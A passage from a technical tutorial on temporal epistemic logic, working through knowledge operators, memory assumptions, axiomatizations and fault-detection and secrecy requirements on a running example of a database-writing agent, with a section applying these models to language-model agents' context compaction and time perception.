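The second row uses the groups from the previous table. At position 1, agent a cannot rule out r1, on which the database holds the record, so K_a lost is false on every run. From position 2, a can distinguish r2 from all the other runs, and *lost* is true on r2, so K_a lost is true there. On r4, a never rules out r3 because it makes no further informative observation. The remaining rows need only the temporal clauses, applied to one run at a time.

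The last row shows that the formula is false at position 0 of r4, so the model does not satisfy it. A checker would report r4 as the counterexample, but on its own the run looks harmless, since the connection only drops the write request and the check then times out. To see why a remains ignorant, the engineer also needs r3, the run that a cannot distinguish from r4.

Now suppose the engineer can rule out time-outs, perhaps because the check runs on the same machine as the database, so only r1 and r2 remain. The write is lost only in r2, where a sees "missing" at position 2, which it does not see in r1. The formula is therefore true at the start of both runs, so the smaller model satisfies it. The same formula with b in place of a still fails, because b sees that the check ran but not its result, and so cannot tell r2 from r1.

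Removing time-outs is not enough if the database copies new records with a delay. "Missing" then no longer proves that the write was lost, so K_a lost is false on r2 as well, and the requirement fails there.

### Knowledge about another agent's knowledge

Nested knowledge operators need no new rule. In the model with all four runs, consider r1 at position 2, where the record is safe and the check has just returned "found". Agent b has seen only that the check finished, so it cannot rule out r2. It can still draw a conclusion about a:

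- On r1, a can rule out every other run, and ¬lost is true, so K_a ¬lost is true.
- On r2, a can rule out every other run, and *lost* is true, so K_a lost is true.
- W_a lost, which is K_a lost ∨ K_a ¬lost, is therefore true on both runs, and K_b W_a lost is true at position 2 of r1.
- *lost* has different values on r1 and r2, so K_b lost and K_b ¬lost are both false.

So b knows that a knows whether the write was lost, and does not know it itself.

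The position of the disjunction matters. K_b(K_a lost ∨ K_a ¬lost) is true here, but K_b K_a lost ∨ K_b K_a ¬lost is false. The second formula requires b to know which of the two things a knows. Since whatever a knows is true, b would then also know whether the write was lost, which it does not.

On r3 and r4 the check has timed out, and b observes this. Neither a nor b can tell these two runs apart, so W_a lost is false on both and b knows that a does not know. At position 2, b therefore knows on every run whether a knows, so the model satisfies X X W_b W_a lost, although b never finds out what happened to the record.

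### The order of X and K

At position 1 of r2, the tool has answered "accepted" and the check is about to run. Two formulas about the next position differ only in the order of their operators:

- X K_a lost is true. At position 2, a sees "missing" and can rule out every run except r2.
- K_a X lost is false. At position 1, a cannot rule out r1, and the write is not lost at position 2 of r1.

The first formula is about what a will know at that time, and the second is about what a can already predict. An agent that will learn something it cannot yet predict satisfies the first formula but not the second.

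With synchronous perfect recall, if K_a X φ is true at (r, n), then X K_a φ is true there too. If agent a cannot tell a run r′ from r at position n+1, its observations on the two runs agree up to n+1, and therefore up to n, so it could not tell them apart at n either. Since a knew X φ at (r, n), X φ is true at (r′, n), so φ is true at (r′, n+1). This holds for every such r′, so a knows φ at (r, n+1).

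In *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi show that adding K_a X φ → X K_a φ to the S5 laws and the standard laws for X and U gives a complete system for synchronous perfect recall. It proves every formula without past operators or common knowledge that is true at all points of all systems with that property. They also show that the converse, X K_a φ → K_a X φ, characterises agents that never learn, provided that time is synchronous. If all the runs also begin in the same state, the set of runs that such an agent considers possible never changes. In the running example, a could never tell r1 from r2, whatever the check returned.

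As the earlier examples with *failed* showed, neither order of F and K implies the other. At the start of r2, for instance, F K_a lost is true and K_a F lost is false. An example for the other direction is a server that restarts exactly once, at position 1 or 2, without any sign that the agent can see. The model has two runs, and *restart* is true only at position 1 of the first and only at position 2 of the second.

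At position 0, K_a F restart is true. The agent knows that the restart will happen, because it happens on both runs. But F K_a restart is false, because the agent never knows that the restart is happening. At position 1 it cannot rule out the second run, on which the restart is still to come, and at position 2 it cannot rule out the first, on which the restart is over. The earlier example of a database that discards writes needed a delay with no upper limit to produce this result. Here the delay is at most two steps, and the result holds because *restart* does not stay true.

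| Implication | True at every point? | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| K_a X φ → X K_a φ | yes | runs that match up to n+1 match up to n |
| X K_a φ → K_a X φ | no | φ = lost, position 1 of r2 |
| K_a G φ → G K_a φ | yes | runs that match up to a later position match up to n |
| G K_a φ → K_a G φ | no | φ = ¬missing, position 0 of r1 |
| K_a F φ → F K_a φ | no | φ = restart, position 0 of either run |
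| F K_a φ → K_a F φ | no | φ = lost, position 0 of r2 |

In the fourth row, "missing" never appears on r1, and at each position a knows that it does not appear there. At position 0, however, a cannot rule out r2, where "missing" appears later.

### What an agent never forgets

By position 2, the agent with the restarting server knows something definite about the past. The restart has happened on both runs, so K_a P restart is true, and it remains true from then on. This is an instance of a general law, which Bollig calls non-forgetting:

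K_a φ → G K_a P φ

If agent a knows φ now, then a will always know that φ was true at some point. The proof uses the same comparison of runs as before.

1. Suppose K_a φ is true at (r, n), and pick any later position m ≥ n. The aim is to show that K_a P φ is true at (r, m).
2. Take any run r′ that a cannot tell from r at position m. Then a's observations on r and r′ agree at every position from 0 to m.
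3. Since n ≤ m, they agree from 0 to n, so a cannot tell r from r′ at position n.
4. Because a knows φ at (r, n), φ is true at (r′, n).
5. Position n is not later than m, so P φ is true at (r′, m).
6. This holds for every such r′, so K_a P φ is true at (r, m). Since m could be any position from n on, G K_a P φ is true at (r, n).

Step 3 relies on a's memory. If a had discarded part of its log by position m, two runs that had looked different to it at n could look alike at m. The proof makes no assumption about φ, which can itself contain K or a temporal operator.

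The simpler formula K_a φ → G K_a φ, without the P, is not a law, because φ may stop being true, as with the processor that knows its clock shows three. In the running example, K_a sent is true at position 0, but from position 1 onward only K_a P sent is. An agent can also lose knowledge of its own ignorance. At position 1 of r2, a knows that it does not know that the write was lost, and one step later it learns of the loss. Witzel (*Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators*, 2010) uses this kind of case to argue that perfect recall preserves an agent's information but not everything the agent knows.

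Knowledge can lapse even though the fact has not changed on the actual run. Suppose another program may delete the record just after the check, without a seeing it. At position 2 of r1, a sees "found" and knows that the database holds the record. At position 3, a cannot rule out a run with the same log on which the other program has deleted the record. K_a stored is then false, even if the record is still there. An agent that reports "your record is in the database" at this point is again asserting something it does not know, although it could still say "the record was there when I checked".

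The engineer can repair this by making the fact *stable*, meaning that once true, it stays true on every run. For example, she might deny all other programs permission to delete the record. With a stable φ, P φ implies φ at every point, so K_a P φ implies K_a φ, and the non-forgetting law becomes K_a φ → G K_a φ. *Timely Coordination in a Multi-Agent System* (2012) states that under perfect recall, knowledge of a stable event is itself stable. In the original model *lost* is stable, which is why K_a lost stays true on r2 from position 2 on.

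The same problem arises when several threads share memory, since a value that one thread has read may be out of date by the time the thread uses it. In *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic*, Nemati and Dam (2025) deal with this by proving that the relevant fact stays true when other threads take steps. Their main example is an algorithm that prevents two threads from being in a critical region at the same time, and part of the proof is that only thread i ever changes the variable flag[i].

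Nemati and Dam's threads remember everything they have observed but cannot count the steps of others, so a thread's knowledge does not change between its own steps. They infer that a thread can carry its knowledge of φ forward but needs a further argument that φ is still true. However, if the thread still knows φ, then φ is true, by the truth law. The argument is needed instead to show that the thread knew φ to begin with, because it could not have known φ if an unseen step by another thread might already have made φ false. An agent that counts steps can know that the record is there at the moment of the check and lose this knowledge one step later, whereas an agent that cannot count them knows it even at the moment of the check only if the fact is safe from interference.

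The formula P φ is stable for every φ, because once φ has been true, it will always have been true at some point in the past. Once K_a P φ is true, it therefore stays true, however briefly φ lasted. Bollig and colleagues rely on this when they define an alarm that sounds as soon as K_a P fault is true. The alarm never sounds unless a fault has occurred, and once it has started, it never has to stop.

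## Deciding what the agent remembers

Synchronous perfect recall, the default so far, describes an agent that keeps every observation and counts every step. Many AI agents do neither, because their software cuts old text to save space and their input often doesn't show how long they have been waiting. Modelling such an agent requires a different relation ∼_a, but the clause for K_a stays the same.

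### Six kinds of memory

The first four relations in the table follow *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024). The window follows *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic under Bounded Recall* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Yu, 2020), but the bound in that paper counts only the observations before the current one, so a bound of 0 there is a window of 1 here. A finite-state memory has finitely many memory states and an update rule that computes the next memory state from the current one and the new observation. The last column applies each relation to r1, the run on which the database stores the record and the check returns "found" at position 2.

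| Agent's memory | a cannot tell (r, n) from (r′, n′) if | K_a stored is true on r1 at |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | O_a(r(n)) = O_a(r′(n′)) | position 2 only |
| Clock | n = n′ and O_a(r(n)) = O_a(r′(n′)) | position 2 only |
| Synchronous perfect recall | n = n′ and O_a(r(k)) = O_a(r′(k)) for every k from 0 to n | position 2 onwards |
| Asynchronous perfect recall | the observations up to n and up to n′ form the same sequence, once consecutive repeats are merged into one | position 2 onwards |
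| Window of w | the last w observations are the same (or all of them, if there are fewer than w) | positions 2 to w + 1 |
| Finite-state memory | the current observation and the memory state are the same | depends on the update rule |

At position 2, "found" rules out every state in which the write was lost, so all six agents know that the database holds the record (a window must have room for at least one observation). From position 3 on, a sees nothing on any run. The memoryless and clock agents then have only a blank observation, which is also consistent with a lost write, so they no longer know that the record is stored. An agent with perfect recall of either kind still has "found" in its log, so it still knows. The window covers positions n − w + 1 to n, so it includes position 2 as long as n ≤ w + 1. With a window of five, a knows that the record is stored through position 6. At position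 7, the window holds five blanks, and a no longer knows this.

A single bit of memory can preserve a's knowledge that the write was stored as well as the full log does. Suppose the update rule sets the bit when a sees "found" and never clears it. The bit is set only on r1, so K_a stored stays true on r1 from position 2. However, the agent forgets a lost write. On r2 it sees "missing" and knows of the loss, but the bit stays at 0, and one step later the agent can't tell r2 from r3 or r4. A third memory value for "missing" would fix this. So an agent can work with very little memory if its designer knows in advance which facts it will need.

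A clock makes no difference in the table, but it does for the server that restarts without any visible sign, at position 1 on one run and position 2 on the other. An agent with a clock knows at position 2 that the restart has happened, even if it remembers nothing else. An agent with asynchronous perfect recall never knows this, because it sees the same thing at every position. Its merged log always has one entry, so it cannot tell position 100 from position 0. For the same reason, an agent can soundly infer that a message was lost after ten steps without a reply only if it can count the steps.

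In an interpreted system, the memory is part of the local state. Comparing local states gives a memoryless agent if the local state is the latest message, and perfect recall if it is the full log. A full log needs infinitely many local states, so modellers usually write a finite model and add the memory through their choice of indistinguishability relation, as *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* does. A finite memory can go into the model itself. For example, adding the "found" bit splits S-end into one state with the bit set and one without, and memoryless semantics on the resulting ten states gives the right answers.

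### Which way an error about memory points

Giving a modelled agent too little memory, like adding runs to the model, can only take knowledge away. A formula such as F K_a stored, in which no knowledge operator is negated, therefore stays true when the agent remembers more. Belardinelli and colleagues prove a result of this kind for formulas about what can happen on some run. If such a formula holds with a given memory window, it also holds with any larger window and with perfect recall.

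In their example, two trains share a tunnel, and a train that has waited for three time steps gives up its place in the queue. To do this, a train needs to remember how long it has waited, which is possible with a window of five but not in a memoryless model. An engineer can therefore start with a small window and enlarge it until the requirement holds. If the requirement already holds with the small window, she doesn't have to model the rest of the log.

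When a requirement says that an agent must not know something, the risk is assuming too little memory. A memoryless agent satisfies "from position 3 on, a does not know whether the database holds the record", but an agent that kept its log violates it on r1. This is why security analyses normally assume that an intruder remembers every message. An engineer who is unsure what an agent retains should assume the least memory it might have when checking that it knows something, and the most when checking that it does not.

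### Ninety-six logics

Halpern and Vardi sorted the logics of knowledge and time in 1989, when papers were using nearly the same notation for systems that behaved differently. As Halpern and colleagues recount, they considered four assumptions, each of which a logic may or may not make:

- **Perfect recall:** an agent never loses the ability to tell two runs apart.
- **No learning:** an agent never gains that ability.
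- **Synchrony:** every agent always knows the time.
- **Unique initial state:** all runs begin in the same state.

Systems fall into 16 classes, depending on whether they are synchronous, whether they have a unique initial state, whether their agents have perfect recall, and whether their agents can learn. There are also six languages, because time may be linear or branching, and with either kind of time the formulas may describe the knowledge of one agent, of several agents, or of several agents together with common knowledge. LTLK uses linear time. In branching time, formulas can also quantify over the possible continuations of a run. Combining the classes with the languages gives 96 logics, half of them with linear time. The running example uses a synchronous system with a unique initial state by default, and its agents have perfect recall and can learn.

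The class of systems "without perfect recall" contains every system, including those whose agents remember everything, because leaving out the assumption of perfect recall does not mean assuming that agents forget. The classification has no separate class for agents with a memory window of five, so it gives no laws specific to them.

*No learning* is the least familiar of the four. It goes back to games in which blindfolded players follow a fixed plan. For a synchronous agent a, it means that if a cannot tell run r from run r′ at position n, it cannot tell them apart at position n + 1 either. The database agent would have this property if its program skipped the check, because it would then see the same things on every run. An agent with this property can still see things change, provided that what it sees never separates two runs it could not separate before.

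If agents are synchronous, never learn, and share a unique initial state, they all consider the same runs possible at all times. They therefore all know the same things, and anything one of them knows is common knowledge.

### Laws that tie knowledge to time

Unless we assume perfect recall or no learning, what an agent knows at one position need not be related to what it knows at the next. Halpern and colleagues show that, without either assumption, the S5 laws and the ordinary laws of X and U are complete, meaning that together they prove every formula that is true at all points of all systems. The same laws remain complete if we add synchrony or a unique initial state, because these properties can be expressed only with past operators. For example, a synchronous agent always satisfies ¬Y ⊤ → K_a ¬Y ⊤, which means that at the start it knows that this is the start.

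Memory adds a connection. The law K_a X φ → X K_a φ, which completes the system for synchronous perfect recall, depends on both parts of that assumption:

- **Clock but no memory:** let φ be *stored*, at position 2 of r1. Agent a sees "found", so it knows that the database will hold the record at the next position. At that position it sees a blank and no longer knows this.
- **Memory but no clock:** let φ be Y found, at the same point. Agent a knows that, at the next position, "found" will be exactly one step in the past. Once there, it cannot tell whether one step has passed or fifty, because its merged log stays the same from then on.

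The converse, X K_a φ → K_a X φ, completes the system for synchronous agents that never learn. It also has two ways to fail:

- **Clock and learning:** the earlier counterexample with *lost*, at position 1 of r2, is of this kind.
- **No learning and no clock:** suppose that an observer c sees only whether the check is over, which it is from position 3. All runs look the same to c, so it never learns to tell any of them apart. At position 2, it is true that c will know at the next position that the check is over. But c does not know at position 2 that the check is about to be over, because for all it can tell, the time is still 0.

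Perfect recall without a clock keeps two laws from the previous section, K_a G φ → G K_a φ and the non-forgetting law. An early draft of the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* conjectured that K_a G φ → G K_a φ was the only law missing from a complete system. Van der Meyden refuted this in 1994, and the law that does complete the system is harder to read:

K_a φ₁ ∧ X(K_a φ₂ ∧ ¬K_a φ₃) → ¬K_a ¬(K_a φ₁ U (K_a φ₂ U ¬φ₃))

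If agent a knows φ₁ now and will know φ₂ but not φ₃ at the next position, then a cannot now rule out a run on which it knows φ₁ for some number of steps, then knows φ₂ for some number of steps, and then φ₃ is false. The formula needs two untils because a cannot count steps. Past operators allow a much simpler version, (K_a φ S K_a ψ) → K_a(K_a φ S K_a ψ). If a has known φ ever since it knew ψ, it knows that it has. For agents that never learn and have no clock, the corresponding law replaces S with U.

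Some of the 96 logics have no complete axiomatization at all, because no program could list exactly the formulas that are true in all their systems. Among the 48 with linear time, this depends on the language:

| Language | Classes with no complete axiomatization |
|---|---|
| One agent | none of the 16 |
| Several agents | 2: no learning with a unique initial state but without synchrony, whether or not the agents have perfect recall |
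| Several agents and common knowledge | 10: every class with perfect recall or no learning, except synchronous no learning with a unique initial state (with or without perfect recall) |

The default semantics therefore has a complete set of axioms for LTLK with future operators, but it has none once common knowledge among several agents is added. This limits anyone who wants to derive properties from axioms. Checking one finite model is a different problem, and the computation it takes also depends on the memory assumption.

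### Transcripts, summaries and notes

If an AI agent's context contains the full transcript of its run, perfect recall is the natural choice. Whether the agent is synchronous is less obvious. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) points out that an agent with synchronous perfect recall can determine the time by counting the observations in its local state. An AI agent can do this with its transcript if every step of the model adds an entry. But if the database can change several times between two tool results, the transcript has one entry where the model has several steps, and asynchronous perfect recall fits better.

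Truncation deletes the oldest text, leaving the agent a window of recent text. If the software always keeps the user's instructions, the window comes with a fixed part. Windows are usually limited in tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, so one long tool result can push out many short ones. A careful modeller therefore assumes that the window holds only as many observations as are sure to fit.

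Many agents summarize instead, which is called compaction. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both do this when the context approaches its limit. *RECAP* (2026) computes each new summary from the previous summary and the interactions since, which is the update rule of a finite-state memory. *CompactionRL* (2026) keeps the most recent turns word for word next to the summary, which amounts to a finite-state memory plus a window.

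A language model writes the summary, so nobody can specify the update rule in advance. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that what survives depends on what the summarizing model rates as important at that moment, and that the agent cannot detect errors from the compacted context alone. In a model for LTLK, the environment should therefore choose the summary. If some summaries of r1 omit "found", then K_a stored can become false at any compaction.

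Summaries can also contain things that never happened. *Agent a* may have planned to tell the user that the record is safe, and the summary may turn this plan into "record stored". *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reports that most of the 29 compaction prompts it surveyed ask for decisions and next steps, and observes that an agent cannot afterwards tell its own plan from an established fact. If "record stored" can appear in the summary on r4, where it is false, as well as on r1, where it is true, an agent that reads it does not know that the record is stored, even on r1. The paper proposes checking each entry against the original history and deleting those without support. If that check were perfect, the false summary on r4 could not occur, and an agent that read "record stored" on r1 would again know that the record is stored.

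The losses in practice seem to depend on the task. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took long runs that had succeeded, compacted the context partway through and had agents finish the task. The strongest of twelve models, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 68.5% of cases, and the average was 56.7%. Some attempts might have failed without compaction too, so these figures do not isolate the effect of compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five methods with four frontier models on three benchmarks of long tasks. None of the methods, including one that saved the full earlier context to a file, consistently beat the default, in which the agent summarizes its own context.

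The agent does not have perfect recall even if that file loses nothing. Until the agent opens the file, its contents are part of the environment's state, like the record in the database. Suppose a has a window of five and its program saves the result of the check to a file at position 3. At position 7 on r1, K_a stored is false. If a reads the file at position 8 and finds the note "found", K_a stored is true again, provided that nobody else can write to the file and that the program saves "found" only after seeing it. So a model of an agent with notes needs actions for writing and reading them, and observations for what each read returns.

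Searching the notes adds further uncertainty because a search may return only the few notes that best match a query, so a note missing from the results may still exist. A search on r1 that misses the note "found" looks the same to the agent as a search on r3, where there was nothing to save.

### Whether a language-model agent has a clock

In the logic, an agent has a clock if it never confuses points at different times. Whether a language model has one depends on whether its context reveals the time. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) tested four models on 68 tasks and asked them after each task how long it had taken, without giving them any timing information. GPT-4o's answer was 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5's was 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. On longer tasks with tools, GPT-4o's answer was "30 seconds" for runs that took ten minutes.

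Newer agents do much better when they can see timing cues. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), three agents completed 23 tasks and then estimated how long each had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see its own session, including timestamps and tool-call durations. After the researchers removed such cues from the transcript, it was off by a factor of 5.38, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were off by about 2.6. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions. Without those questions, the three agents were off by factors of 1.4 to 2.0. So the agents relied largely on cues in the transcript to judge time, but without them they could still make a rough guess from the amount of work they had done.

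In the main experiment in *AgentTime*, agents were told to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours, on 222 tasks. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. The agents could check the time whenever they wanted, so these figures reflect both whether they knew the time and whether they acted on it. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. Given 16 times as long for the same task, it worked only 1.9 times as long. In one run that bears on knowing the time, Fable was asked to spend 75 seconds on a question, but it thought for ten minutes before first checking the time and answered after 15 minutes. A model receives no new observations while it is thinking, so it has no way to measure how much time has passed.

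The gap between two messages from a user is harder still, because the agent does no work during it. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios, from stock prices to published regulations. Each ends with a question that the agent can answer from earlier results or by calling a tool again. They made three versions of each conversation, differing only in how long the user waited before the last question, and kept the 3,016 cases in which human annotators clearly preferred one of the two responses. The score averages the agent's rate of agreement with the annotators on cases where they preferred the earlier results and on cases where they preferred a new tool call, so guessing gives 50%.

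Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. No model could have done well, because the three versions are then the same text and the agent cannot tell which point it is at. With timestamps it can, yet no model exceeded 65%. Most models called tools more often when given timestamps, whether or not the annotators wanted them to. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of turns as a substitute for time. The number of turns gives some idea of how long the agent has worked, but not of how long the user was away. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen3, are now old.

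A newer experiment found the same gap between having access to the time and using it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, gave five models the record of an appointment, such as a medical check-up, with notes on how to prepare for it. The user then returned before or after the appointment date and asked how to plan the evening. The researchers collected 940 responses, varying only the current date and how the models could learn it. When the question did not include the current date, the models reliably looked it up with a clock tool, but they still often told the user to prepare for an appointment that had passed, sometimes after noting in their reasoning that it had. This error disappeared when the input stated outright that the appointment date had passed.

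By the definition of K, those models knew that the date had passed only once the clock tool answered. This suggests treating a language-model agent as asynchronous and making each clock reading an observation. If the engineer wants agent a to conclude, after ten minutes without a reply, that its message was lost, she can have the software timestamp every tool result or send the agent a message when the ten minutes are up. The formal model stays finite because its counter only has to run to the deadline.

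## Writing requirements about what an agent must or must not know

Once the engineer has settled on a model and on what each agent remembers, she can write down what the agents have to know. Most requirements of this kind follow one of six patterns:

| Requirement | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing before acting | G(act → K_a safe) | whenever a acts, it knows that the action is safe |
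| Eventual detection | G(fault → F K_a P fault) | after every fault, a will at some point know that a fault has occurred |
| Detection within D steps | G(fault → F≤D K_a P fault) | a knows this at most D steps after the fault |
| Detection by one of several agents | G(fault → F≤D (K_a P fault ∨ K_b P fault)) | at most D steps after the fault, a or b knows of it |
| Secrecy | G ¬K_a P secret | a never knows that the secret event has occurred |
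| Knowing whether another agent knows | G W_b W_a φ | b always knows whether a knows whether φ |

Here F≤D φ is short for φ ∨ X φ ∨ … ∨ X^D φ, where X^D stands for D next-step operators in a row. The agents have synchronous perfect recall throughout.

### Knowing before acting

The database agent should not tell its user that the record is saved unless it knows that it is. This requirement is written G(report → K_a stored). To check the formula, the engineer adds to the nine-state model a fact *report*, which is true at position 3 on the runs where a reports success. A program that reports success whenever the tool has answered "accepted" fails on r2, r3 and r4. A program that reports success only after "found" passes, because it does so only on r1, where a knows that the database holds the record.

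The user presumably cares only that the report is true, which is the simpler requirement G(report → stored). *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* proves that this kind of requirement is equivalent to the one about knowledge if a's local state determines whether it acts. Suppose a acts at some point without knowing that the action is safe. Then at some other point a has the same local state but the action is not safe. Since its local state is the same, a acts there too and violates G(act → safe). The converse follows from the truth law. In the paper's example, a cash machine may pay only customers with good credit. When it cannot reach the bank, it has to turn away even a customer whose credit is good, although its specification doesn't mention knowledge.

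An engineer with a finished program can therefore check the formula without K. The version with K is more useful during design, because she can see from it that no program that meets the requirement can report success before the agent has an observation that rules out a lost write.

A language model with randomly sampled output does not meet the theorem's condition, since the same context can lead to different actions. But the argument still works if the formal model has a run for every action the program allows in a given context, and *safe* concerns only the present or the past. For example, if the agent may report success after a time-out, then on some run it reports success after a lost write.

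The requirement G(report → K_a stored) is *vacuously* true of an agent that never reports anything. The engineer can detect this by also checking G ¬report. If that formula holds, the original requirement holds whatever the agent knows. She can also require the agent to report, for example with F K_a stored → F report, which means that if a ever learns that the record is stored, it reports this at some point. Detection requirements can also be vacuously true, since a model without faults satisfies all of them.

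### Eventual and bounded detection

Bollig compares four small systems in which agent a sees two facts, p and r, but not the fault. One can read p as "running normally" and r as "recovering". Braces enclose the facts that hold at each position. A star means any finite number of repetitions, including none, ω means endless repetition, and + means "or".

| System | Runs | When a knows of the fault |
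|---|---|---|
| Instant | `{p}^ω + {p}* {fault} {p}^ω` | at once, because p is missing |
| Two-step | `{p}^ω + {p}* {p, fault} {p} {r}^ω` | two steps later, when r appears |
| Open-ended | `{p}^ω + {p}* {p, fault} {p}* {r}^ω` | when r appears, after any finite delay |
| Silent | `{p}^ω + {p}* {p, fault} {p}^ω` | never |

The open-ended system guarantees eventual detection but not bounded detection. On every run with a fault, r eventually appears, and it never appears without a fault, so the system satisfies G(fault → F K_a P fault). But for any D, some run has a fault followed by more than D further positions with p. During those positions, a cannot rule out the run without a fault, so the system fails the bounded requirement for every D.

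This difference depends on leaving out the run on which the fault occurs and p continues for ever. A plain graph of states and arrows cannot leave it out while allowing every finite delay, and Bollig notes that in such graphs eventual detection implies detection within a fixed bound. If the graph has n states and a fault is still undetected n² steps later, then some run without a fault has looked the same to a all along. From the fault onwards, the two runs pass through n² + 1 pairs of states. There are only n² different pairs, so one pair occurs twice. Repeating the stretch between its two occurrences for ever gives a run with a fault that a never detects, so eventual detection fails as well. An engineer who gets a "yes" for eventual detection and a "no" for every bound has therefore excluded some runs separately, perhaps on the grounds that the network always recovers, and the result depends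 on that assumption being true.

A bound on detection delay also lets the agent rule out earlier faults. Bollig proves that one agent detects every fault within D steps if and only if, from position D on, whenever no fault has occurred so far, the agent knows that none had occurred by D steps ago. In the open-ended system, a can never rule out an earlier fault, however long it has seen only p.

The operator P is easy to forget. Without it, the requirement becomes G(fault → F K_a fault), which the two-step system fails even though agent a detects every fault. The fault is over by the time r appears, so a cannot know that it is happening now. The formula for the lost write, G(lost → F K_a lost), did not need P because *lost* stays true.

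### What any detector could do

Control engineers usually define detection without mentioning knowledge. A *D-delay diagnoser* is a function that takes the sequence of a's observations so far and returns 1 (alarm) or 0 (no alarm), subject to two conditions:

- If no fault has occurred so far, it returns 0.
- If a fault occurred at position i, it returns 1 at position i + D and at every later position.

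Bollig and colleagues prove that such a function exists exactly when the system satisfies G(fault → F≤D K_a P fault).

Suppose first that the formula holds. Let the function return 1 exactly when K_a P fault is true, which depends only on a's observations. As shown earlier, this alarm never sounds without a fault and never stops once it starts. If a fault occurs at position i, the formula guarantees that the alarm starts by position i + D.

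Now suppose that a D-delay diagnoser exists and that a fault occurs at position i of a run. The diagnoser returns 1 at position i + D. It also returns 1 there in every run that agent a cannot distinguish from the actual one at that position, because the observations are the same. The first condition forbids false alarms, so a fault must already have occurred in each of these runs. Therefore K_a P fault is true.

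The proof does not depend on how the diagnoser works, so if the formula fails, no rule, neural network or human with the same observations can detect every fault within D steps without raising a false alarm. In the nine-state model, agent a cannot distinguish r4, where the write is lost, from r3, where it is stored. More computing power would not help a tell them apart, but a second attempt to read the record might. The result does not apply to detectors that are allowed some false alarms, as statistical ones usually are.

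A designer may still want the best possible alarm for a system in which some faults are undetectable. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) introduces a specification language for this purpose, and *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (2017) explains that its knowledge operator expresses certainty given the available observations. Three of its requirements, in simplified form, are:

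- **Correctness**, G(alarm → P fault): every alarm follows a fault.
- **Completeness**, G(fault → F alarm): every fault leads to an alarm.
- **Maximality**, G(K_a P fault → alarm): the alarm is on whenever the observations make a past fault certain.

Linear temporal logic with past operators can express the first two, but maximality needs K. By the argument about the cash machine, if the observations determine the alarm, correctness implies that the alarm is on only when a knows that a fault has occurred. A correct and maximal alarm is therefore on exactly when K_a P fault is true. For lost writes in the nine-state model, this alarm is on from position 2 in r2 and stays off in r4.

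### Several observers

Sometimes only one of several agents needs to notice a fault. In another of Bollig's systems, a hidden fault occurs after any number of uneventful steps, and one step later a signal reaches either agent a or agent b, but never both. The agent that gets the signal knows of the fault, so the requirement for several agents holds with D = 1. Neither agent could meet the requirement alone, because each misses the faults whose signal goes to the other.

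The link between alarms and the all-clear does not hold here. As long as no fault has occurred, neither a nor b can rule out one whose signal went to the other. So neither agent ever knows that there has been no fault, however long the system runs without one.

The requirement also fails if the agents would have to combine their information to know the fact. Suppose a reads one sensor, b reads another, and a fault has occurred exactly when the readings differ. Any single reading is compatible with both a fault and no fault, so neither agent ever knows whether one has occurred. If the agents will send their readings to a common place, the engineer should add a third agent that sees both readings and write the requirement about that agent.

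A supervisor often needs to know whether another agent has some information, without needing the information itself. In the running example, b should be able to tell whether a knows what happened to the write, so that it can call a human if a does not. This requirement is G W_b W_a lost, and the nine-state model satisfies it because b sees whether the check finished. If b saw only "sent" and "accepted", it could not tell r1 from r3 at position 2. On r1 a knows whether the write was lost and on r3 it does not, so the requirement would fail. K_b W_a lost is stronger, since it is true only if a does know. After a time-out it is false, even though b knows that a does not know whether the write was lost.

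A requirement about the order of actions can imply nested knowledge without mentioning it. Suppose that agent b may delete its backup only after agent a has reported success, that a may report success only if the database holds the record, and that a stored record stays stored. A theorem in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* implies that when b deletes the backup, it must know that a knows the record is stored (K_b K_a stored), provided that each agent's local state determines its action and each remembers having acted. If b cannot see a's report, or anything else that reveals what a knows, it can therefore never safely delete the backup.

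### Keeping a secret

The secrecy pattern, G ¬K_a P secret, expresses opacity as a formula. It holds exactly if, whenever the secret event has occurred, some run on which it has not occurred looks the same to a. If the secret is the fault in Bollig's four systems, the formula holds for the silent system and fails for the other three.

Omitting P does more harm here than in a detection requirement, where it would probably just make a good system fail the check. The two-step system satisfies G ¬K_a secret. When the secret event happens, a sees p as usual, and when r appears two steps later, the event is over. So a never knows that the event is happening *now*, although it always finds out that the event has happened.

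Even with P, the formula keeps only one of the two answers secret. Suppose b, who must not learn that a write was lost, sees whether the check returned "found" but cannot tell "missing" from a time-out. On r2 and r4, b cannot rule out r3, where the record is stored, so G ¬K_b P lost holds. But on r1, b sees "found" and knows that the write was not lost. Bollig suggests that one-sided secrecy can be enough for access to a confidential file, where only the access is sensitive. For a fact such as health status, the absence of a condition may be as private as its presence. The two-sided requirement is G ¬(K_b P lost ∨ K_b ¬P lost), or G ¬W_b P lost for short.

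In the running example, this formula fails at position 0 even without a leak, because nothing has been lost yet and b knows this. The engineer should apply it only from the position where the secret is decided, as in X G ¬W_b P lost. The original model, in which b sees only whether the check finished, satisfies this version, but the system in which b sees "found" fails it on r1.

### Knowing why

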